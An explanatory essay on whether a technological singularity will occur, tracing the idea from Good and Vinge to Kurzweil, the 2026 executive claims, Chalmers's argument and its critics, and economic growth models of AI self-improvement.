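# Will there be a technological singularity? The evidence for and against, and the ways it could fail to arrive

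## What a technological singularity is, and what would count as its not arriving

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast and deep that people living before it cannot predict life after it. Most writers who expect one think machines will bring it about. Once an artificial intelligence (AI) system can design AI systems, it could help build a better one, which could help build a better one still, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this process led rapidly to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above that of the most intelligent human, the result would be an intelligence explosion. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a formula stops giving finite answers.

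Whether a singularity is realistic depends a good deal on which of several meanings the word has. Some versions could come true while others fail, and one conflicts with known physics.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the term is second-hand. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about accelerating technology. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark does not mention thinking machines, and Vinge (1993) took von Neumann to be talking about ordinary progress.

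The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would then never need to invent anything else, he wrote, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a second mechanism, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls a speed explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). If AI systems design computer chips, faster chips speed up those systems, so they finish designing the next chip sooner. Either explosion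 could happen without the other, since a machine might think faster without thinking any better.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its current name in a 1983 opinion article and spread it with a 1993 symposium paper. The paper describes four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He insisted that superhuman intelligence was essential to a singularity, and thought that without it people would only have a glut of technology that they never properly absorbed.

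The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reproduces the book's definition of the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". According to the journalist Harsh Shivam in *AI singularity explained*, Kurzweil predicted human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence around 2045. Kurzweil stood by this timetable in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

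### Schools and senses

By 2007 people used the word in such different ways that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools. Kurzweil's school, "accelerating change", holds that progress follows a regular curve, which anyone can extend to see roughly what is coming and when. Vinge's, the "event horizon", holds that the future after superintelligence cannot be predicted. Good's, the "intelligence explosion", is about minds improving minds.

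Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity", from the weakest claim to the strongest. In the loose sense, it is ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, it is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity within a finite time. The core sense matches the view of Good's school, while the loose sense covers the views of both Kurzweil and Vinge, who disagree with each other.

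Their disagreement is about prediction. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that no signal from inside can cross. In Vinge's version, the limit is on forecasting, which has so far always been about a world run by human minds. We can guess what other people will want and what they will manage to build, but we can't do this for a mind far above our own, so forecasting fails once such minds begin to steer events. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared our understanding of what lies past that point to a flatworm's understanding of opera, and granted that this makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. Because this version defines the singularity by its unpredictability, a century of marvels that someone had correctly forecast in detail would not qualify.

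Kurzweil, by contrast, assumes that the world after human-level AI is partly predictable, because he extends trends past that point and describes life afterwards. If his curve still holds in 2045, then at least one large fact about the world after superintelligence was foreseeable. But if Vinge is right, nobody has grounds to trust the curve once human research no longer drives it. Yudkowsky thought the smooth curve was also hard to reconcile with Good's argument, because a new and better kind of researcher should make it steeper. Forecasters can partly avoid the problem Vinge raised by predicting when the horizon will arrive but not what follows, as he did with his window of 2005 to 2030, but extrapolating trends past the horizon is harder to defend.

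### Three growth curves

Much of the dispute is about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A logistic curve is S-shaped, rising quickly and then leveling off at a ceiling.

Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the speed explosion, which Chalmers quotes, illustrates the hyperbolic case. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience time, and the researchers are AIs running on those computers. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so an infinite number of doublings fits inside four years.

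The table compares that series with an exponential curve and a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 16. All three start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Years (t) | Exponential: 2^(t/2) | Hyperbolic: 4/(4 − t) | Logistic: 16/(1 + 15 × (7/15)^(t/2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 3.5 |
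| 4 | 4 | infinite | 3.8 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 12.0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | – | 15.9 |

Measurements from the first two years would hardly distinguish the curves. The hyperbola then pulls away within months. The exponential and the logistic stay close until about year four, so a long run of steady doublings is poor evidence that growth has no limit.

The feeling that we are at a turning point isn't evidence of anything either. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth observes that from any position on an exponential curve, the stretch ahead looks impossibly steep and the stretch behind looks flat. People in every decade of exponential growth could therefore think they lived at the critical moment. Seth's point doesn't carry over to hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. A person with good records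 could notice this well before the end date, so the doubling time is a better thing to watch than the steepness.

No real quantity will reach infinity, so any hyperbolic growth must eventually level off. Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics, or merely a finite supply of energy, would cut the series short. But he replies that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, and that machines might still reach those limits quickly. Whether there is room for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on where growth levels off. A logistic curve could include one in its steep part if its ceiling were far above human ability, but not if the ceiling were just above the best human scientist.

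### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several heads of technology companies said that the singularity had begun or was close. Elon Musk said so on X in January and again on 22 July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on 20 May that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast released on 25 July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported the remark and his view that the result would be hugely positive. The payments company Stripe told its investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January. By November, *Welcome to the singularity*, a *Fortune* feature by Kahn (2026), described a general view among Silicon Valley's leaders that AI now drives change faster than humans can keep up with.

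These people did not all mean the same thing. Hassabis spoke of foothills, which implies that the singularity is still ahead. Altman had written in June 2025 of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and Shivam points out that the same essay distinguished this from an AI system autonomously updating its own code. According to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*, Stripe's executives called the term vague and possibly overused. They based their date on a shift in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the founding of new firms, and such a shift is at most a singularity in the loose sense.

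The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, so far as he knew, none of the chief executives had defined the word. He then tested several definitions himself. He argued that technological growth has not escaped human control, because people can still switch the systems off. He also argued that humans have not merged with machines and that the future has not become completely unpredictable. For Good's definition, he used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. By his count in July, AI could do at most two of them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed we had passed the threshold, since Altman had recently suggested that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's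 research only by March 2028.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did say what he meant by a singularity in *Import AI 477* (2026), so Marcus's complaint does not apply to him. He meant that AI systems speed up scientific and technical progress as a whole so drastically that humans find it hard to keep up. He believed that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that this had begun. He pointed to AI's mathematical work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture, viruses that researchers had used AI to design from scratch, and AI systems operating laboratory equipment. He also cited Anthropic's researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

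Clark's definition is clear but weaker than Vinge's, even though he quotes Vinge in support. It does not require superintelligence or a future that cannot be predicted. Clark's examples show that AI contributes at the frontier of several sciences, but they do not yet measure a speed-up of science overall, which he himself expects in the coming years.

A singularity might arrive without anyone being able to tell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested something like this in a comment to Business Insider that appears in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, where he compared the moment to falling into a black hole. The traveller crosses the event horizon and is cut off for ever from the rest of the universe, but everything seems the same as before. If the comparison is sound, neither the ordinary feel of daily life nor Altman's sense of the moment is evidence of whether he is right.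 The comparison is imperfect, because a distant astronomer can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies, but nobody can observe human history from a distance. Bostrom did not say that we have crossed the horizon. He saw only "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in systems that still cannot learn continually, and he likened using them to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

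### What to look for

A prediction that a singularity will happen can't be proved wrong unless it has a deadline. Chalmers gives rough deadlines, allowing centuries for human-level AI to appear, decades more for AI to surpass the most intelligent human, and further decades for it to reach superintelligence. Deadlines like these make each sense of "singularity" testable.

Clark's wording is a good start for defining the loose sense of a singularity. In that sense, the singularity would have arrived if discovery and production, measured across many fields, grew several times faster than in any earlier period and kept doing so for years. It would have failed to arrive if AI had spread through laboratories and companies everywhere and those growth rates had stayed in their old range. This test lacks a threshold, and until people agree on one in advance, anybody can claim that the singularity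 has arrived by picking a data series that happened to jump.

Testing for a singularity in the event-horizon sense requires scoring forecasts. The singularity would have arrived if, after machines above human level took over research, forecasters who used to do tolerably well five years ahead began to do no better than chance on nearly every subject at once. People could recognise this only afterwards. The singularity would not have arrived if superintelligence never came, or if it existed and five-year forecasts still held up.

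A singularity in the core sense requires AI systems to design better successors without human direction, over several generations, until they reach superintelligence. Chalmers defines superintelligence as a mind as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The singularity fails to arrive if machines match human AI researchers and work on their own improvement for decades, but gain less with each round. It also fails to arrive if machines never match those researchers. Vinge described this second outcome in 1993, with hardware performance levelling off because nobody can automate the design work behind it. His 2007 talk added software projects that fail however much money is spent on them, weakening demand for faster chips, and ageing enthusiasts in 2040 who wander about asking where the Singularity is.

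A singularity in the strict sense cannot happen if accepted physics is right. We could still see an approach to one, because the doubling time would shrink by a steady fraction through many doublings in a row. The approach would be over once doublings began to take longer again.

A nuclear war or a lasting ban on the research would prevent a singularity without refuting Good's argument. Chalmers calls such things defeaters, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more such systems, whether by disaster, disinclination or active prevention. His claim is only about what happens in their absence. If no singularity has arrived by 2100, anyone explaining why will have to ask whether the technology reached a limit or something stopped the people and machines building it.

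## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion and the objections to it

Good's argument goes directly from one machine that is better than people at designing machines to an explosion, leaving out the repeated steps in between. The philosopher Toby Ord describes these steps in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work, including AI research. The process fails if any step fails, and the philosophical dispute is mostly about which step, if any, would fail.

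Chalmers laid the argument out in premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step they reject. In his notation, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence. With his rough deadlines filled in, the premises are:

1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI within centuries.
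2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow AI within decades.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow AI+ within decades.

It follows that, absent defeaters, superintelligence will exist within a few centuries.

### Whether machines can match human thought

Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. One is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain's processes on a computer. If the brain is a machine, and we will one day be able to copy its workings closely enough, the copy will behave roughly as the brain does and count as AI. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone for this argument. He therefore sets aside John Searle's objection that a machine might act intelligently while understanding nothing, because a machine that did superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

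Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the only beings who ask about it live on such a planet, so we can infer little from our existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

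An older objection is that no machine could ever match human intelligence. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable. Lucas said that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so the human mind is not such a system. The physicist Roger Penrose argued similarly and suggested that the mind relies on quantum processes that no algorithm reproduces. Hubert Dreyfus held that human skill doesn't consist in following explicit rules. Chalmers thinks all three are wrong, but his main reply is that his argument doesn't depend on their being wrong, because its premises don't require an AI to be a conventional computer program. If brains exploit quantum processes, engineers could exploit them too, and if brains work by something like neural networks, so can machines.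 This reply fails only if nonphysical processes steer our behaviour and nobody could reproduce them. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, but he sees little evidence for this form.

The mathematical results of 2026, such as the work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture that Jack Clark cites, remove most of the importance of Lucas's objection, though they don't refute its logic. Whatever formal system a machine's proofs belong to still has true sentences that it cannot prove. But Penrose expected non-algorithmic insight to show in mathematics, and AI systems running on ordinary digital computers now do original work there. If human mathematicians do have a power that computers lack, research mathematics doesn't seem to require it. The results count less against Dreyfus, because he attacked rule-following systems and today's systems are neural networks.

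### From human level to superintelligence

The second premise depends on how the first AI is created. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, and brain emulation isn't extendible on its own, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm and train the system for longer. An opponent of the premise would have to argue that human intelligence is at or near a peak, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level, and Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible.

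The third premise uses Good's reasoning. Let AI₁ be the first system above human level, AI₀ its maker, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ is a better designer than AI₀, so it can create an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ. AI₂ can do the same, and the chain continues by mathematical induction. If we treat δ as a ratio, a gain of 10 per cent per generation multiplies intelligence a hundredfold in 49 generations.

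This argument assumes that the gains don't shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system over enough generations, but the gains can't shrink much over those generations. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

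Chalmers grants that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies with the example of Alan Turing, who he thinks had a relatively small advantage in design ability over the average person. Turing nevertheless helped design the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Chalmers also thinks that speed could make up for some missing intelligence. In his 2012 reply, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would be far beyond us even if its individual thoughts were no better than theirs.

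He doesn't present any of this as proof. He wrote that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. He also reported a parody by a teacher in a Berkeley audience, who defined a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and because pupils' brains limit how much they can learn. AI designers, unlike teachers, can change the brain itself. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's argument convincing. It also needs evidence that proportionality holds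 for AI design.

Some readers will doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, but Chalmers has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on this. It requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and others we care about, such as doing science. Without that link, the result could be programs that write ever better programs but are useful for nothing else, which would hardly count as a singularity.

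### Why "absent defeaters" does not empty the argument

Chalmers limits the word "defeater" to whatever stops intelligent systems from using a capacity that they have. If it covered anything that prevents a singularity, his conclusion that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters would be trivially true. One example of a defeater is an AI+ that could build a better successor but decides that a successor would not be in its interests. Diminishing returns do not count as a defeater, because a system that cannot design anything better than itself has no unused capacity, so the argument is wrong if returns fall fast enough.

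The distinction is not always clear, and Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could fall into either category. If a singularity fails to happen, he expects the most likely reason to be motivational, with either people preventing it or the machines choosing not to continue.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the same idea as a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

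Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of change is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and growth is linear.

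In Bostrom's explosive case, recalcitrance (how hard a system is to improve) falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. He argued for this from history. If systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, the same effort produced ever larger gains, which implies recalcitrance of 1/I. The философher David Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) what happens if the system adds its own effort, equal to the human effort at the start and growing with I. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

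Thorstad rejects both halves of the supposition. He argues that the regular doubling of hardware doesn't show that machine intelligence doubled with it. He also argues that the effort wasn't constant, because the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 and companies made up for it with far more labour and capital. If he is right, recalcitrance has been rising, and Bostrom's formula then gives slower than exponential growth.

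This criticism of the historical argument holds up, because the record Bostrom appealed to supports the opposite conclusion. But it doesn't settle how recalcitrance behaves in AI software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the returns to software research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The first emulated brain would be easy to improve, a system could absorb the contents of the Library of Congress, and engineers could run it on faster hardware. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would be large and lasting enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might pass some level of general reasoning and use it to improve its own design. Thorstad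 thinks these suggestions only restate the hope that recalcitrance will be low.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Unlike Lucas or Dreyfus, Thorstad grants that the idea of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts only that they would then improve so fast for so long. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and most advocates expect faster growth. The growth must also last. A well-known 1960 model of world population, based on fitting a hyperbolic curve to past growth, implied an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad says a singularity is such an unusual claim that it starts with a low probability, so its advocates must provide strong evidence.

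*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the burden-of-proof objection more bluntly, stating that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in sixty years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Good's argument concerns what happens once machines design machines better than people do, and for nearly all of that time machines did hardly any designing. Advocates and sceptics would both have predicted no explosion during that period.

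Thorstad's contrast between exponential and hyperbolic curves also understates the range of possible growth paths. Ord shows that a quantity can outgrow every exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. And growth that must eventually level off might still follow a hyperbola closely over a very large range of abilities.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. AIs doing research would face the same decline, although he grants that they would cope better with the volume of existing knowledge, which is one cause of the decline among humans. But his claim is about what a fixed amount of research yields, and in Good's loop every improvement increases the amount of research. Whether the extra research outpaces the growing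 difficulty is a quantitative question that philosophical argument cannot answer, though growth models can state it precisely.

A bottleneck is a step that nobody can speed up with the rest, and one is enough to slow the whole process. If a tenth of a procedure's running time can't shrink, the procedure can never run more than ten times faster, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. Mining, chip factories and power stations are obvious candidates. Thorstad adds physical constraints, such as overheating circuits and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers never denied that there are limits, so he and Thorstad disagree here about how soon those limits take effect.

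Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

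This evidence depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one. The freedom to choose a scale also weakens Thorstad's case, but it doesn't remove the gap between inputs and abilities. Ord notes that many recent models track how efficiently an AI system does research at a fixed level of ability, so they describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), software progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are high enough in both efficiency and capability.

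### Turing as evidence

Thorstad also makes two objections to Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis. The first is that the Turing example is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in the 1940s and still expect them to fall over a long run of self-improvement. This objection is hard to answer, because one observation can't show how returns change over time.

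The second objection is that Chalmers slides from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. Chalmers could respond by using the version of his argument that refers only to design ability. Thorstad replies that the Turing example would then fail, because Turing's machines had no clear ability to design anything and his lead over an average person in design ability was surely not small. The point about machines is now out of date. Ord lists AI systems that have found better training algorithms, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. These contributions are only partial, but the design ability that has to grow now exists in machines and researchers can measure it, so the proportionality thesis no longer has to rest on an anecdote about Turing.

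### Walsh's six objections and Yampolskiy's answers

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, he suggested that we might have to painfully program much of the improvement ourselves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered him point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near*. Yampolskiy had published almost the same objections a year before Walsh did, but he still leaned towards expecting a singularity.

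| Objection | Walsh | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. | Nobody has tried. With thousands of years of training, a dog might. |
| Human level | Nothing makes our level of intelligence a tipping point. | It may be special, because an idealised human and a universal computer can compute the same functions. |
| Meta-intelligence | Doing a task well is different from getting better at learning. Better speech recognition did not improve deep learning. | A system that beats us at everything beats us at AI research too, though it remains speculation that intelligence can keep rising. |
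| Diminishing returns | If each gain is half the last, the total stays bounded. | Some shrinking series still add up to infinity, such as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … |
| Limits | Physics, or the complexity of intelligence itself, may impose a ceiling not far above us. | The ceiling may be too far away to matter. |
| Complexity | Some problems defeat even exponential gains in performance, and others have no general solution at all. | Superintelligence doesn't require solving those, and plenty of solvable problems remain. |

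Yampolskiy's answer about human-level intelligence is the least convincing. Any laptop with enough memory is a universal computer, but that is no evidence of how well it designs AI. His argument about the dog is not much better. Walsh's objection also has a gap, though, because speed does little for a dog but greatly helps a system that can already do research, by shortening the calendar time between generations of AI.

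Intelligence can grow without limit even if each generation gains less than the one before, but the growth can be too slow to matter in practice. Suppose the nth generation gains 10/n per cent, so that the first gains 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent and the third about 3.3 per cent. Intelligence would still grow without limit, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. Unlimited growth is therefore not enough for an explosion, which also needs the gains to hold up from one generation to the next.

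Yampolskiy called meta-intelligence probably the strongest of the six, and Walsh also ranked it among the strongest. It is close to Thorstad's second charge. It also bears on both Chalmers's second premise and his third, since Walsh sees no reason why people should soon be able to improve the learning algorithm behind a human-level AI. His evidence was that people had worked hard for every advance in deep learning up to 2016. Ord's examples show that machines now do some of this work, but not that their contribution grows as fast as their other abilities.

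### The weaker claim

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought reply to critics such as Thorstad by separately defending a strong and a weak version of the singularity hypothesis. They support the strong version, which makes ambitious assumptions about growth, with a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning. They think the arguments for the weak version are much better, and that it should worry people concerned with AI safety nearly as much. A talk abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

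Into AI Safety's podcast interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* includes the complaint that people retreat to weaker versions of the claim when challenged. Retreating to a better-supported claim is reasonable if the conclusions are weakened to match. As Thorstad explains in his paper, they should be, because a slower rise gives rivals and governments time to react, and less powerful machines are less able to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The weak version could also come true without a singularity in Chalmers's core sense, because a burst of progress might stop well short of superintelligence.

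Several of Thorstad's objections are much weaker against a more modest claim, which starts with a higher probability and needs less evidence. Thorstad himself says that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Ultimate physical limits hardly matter for such a small advance, although the time it takes to build factories and power stations still might.

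The objection from bottlenecks still holds, because they slow the first round of improvement as much as the fiftieth. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, AI research could still go up to ten times faster and fit a decade of progress into a year, which would be enough for the weak version. If half the work can't be sped up, research could at most double in speed. Copying may create another bottleneck, since a thousand copies of one AI researcher would share the same blind spots. But copies of the best researcher would all be as good as the original, whereas a company that hires a thousand more people has to take steadily weaker candidates.

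The gap between inputs and intelligence is only partly an objection to an intelligence explosion. AI improved enormously over the past decade despite that gap, so squeezing a decade of progress into a year would bring the same improvement. But computing power also increased hugely over that decade. If software research alone speeds up while the supply of chips grows at its usual pace, a year of faster research will produce less progress than ten ordinary years.

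## Growth models: when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Chalmers's argument requires the gains from one generation of AI to the next not to shrink. Economists can state this requirement exactly using their existing equations for human research, in which more researchers make more discoveries but each discovery is harder than the last. When AI automates research, discoveries about AI also increase the number of researchers.

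### The condition for an explosion

Let A be software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. Let I be the research input, such as the number of researchers at work. The usual model, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also uses, can be written as

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

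The constant θ only sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how progress scales with research effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the progress from a given research effort by 2^β.

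As long as people do the research, I grows only as fast as laboratories hire. If I grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast, because at that pace the extra researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. This ratio, the returns to research (r), is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to A, so we can replace I with cA, where c depends on how many chips there are. The equation becomes

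growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β set to 1 for simplicity, λ equals r and the factor becomes 2^(1 − r). The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

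| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Months until A has grown 8-fold | 16 | 18 | 21 |
| Months until A has grown 1,024-fold | 35 | 60 | 121 |
| Months until A has grown about a millionfold | 43 | 120 | 605 |
| Month in which the formula reaches infinity | 46 | never | never |

At r = 0.8, the eleventh doubling takes two years, four times as long as the first. Growth is certainly slowing, but before that doubling begins, A has already grown a thousandfold in about ten years. An r below 1 therefore rules out a runaway but not a very large change. Early measurements will again do little to distinguish the explosive case from the fading one, since the explosive case reaches an eightfold gain only five months sooner.

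The timetable depends on the individual values of λ and β as well as on r. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, which makes r 1.25. With a first doubling of six months, the formula reaches infinity after 111 months. With the same r and first doubling time but a β of 1, it reaches infinity after 38 months.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea instantly produced better researchers. In practice a laboratory has to train a new system, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. In the example with r = 1.2, the fourteenth doubling and all later ones would take less than a month each. A laboratory that needed a month to train a system would by then be improving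 more slowly than the equation predicts. But its software would already be about 8,000 times as efficient as at the start, so Ord's result is a much better argument against a singularity in the strict sense than against an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research input over the period when people did the research. The best-known estimates, by Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2024, appear in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* *GATE* summarises the results as about 1.25 across several domains, including computer vision and computer chess. For computer vision alone, the figure is about 1.4.

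These numbers are above the threshold, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. *GATE* allows for uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten in β. If we spread that evenly around the default value and hold λ fixed, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4. Chess programs and image classifiers are also not the systems that would do the research in an intelligence explosion.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gets closer to those systems. It mainly measures how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen, after subtracting improvements in hardware. That figure comes from the prices of a small set of open-weight models over a short period, so the paper pools it with three estimates of training efficiency. In the pooled estimate, efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 a year (0.92 on a logarithmic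 scale). The paper measures research input by the number of staff at AI companies, which multiplies by about 2.4 a year (0.86 on the same scale). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07.

If the paper overestimates efficiency growth by only 7 per cent, r is exactly 1. If the GPQA figure alone is right, r is 1.36. The staff numbers could also be misleading, because one of their sources is OpenAI's total headcount. If OpenAI hired salespeople faster than scientists, its research staff grew more slowly than its headcount, and the true r is higher.

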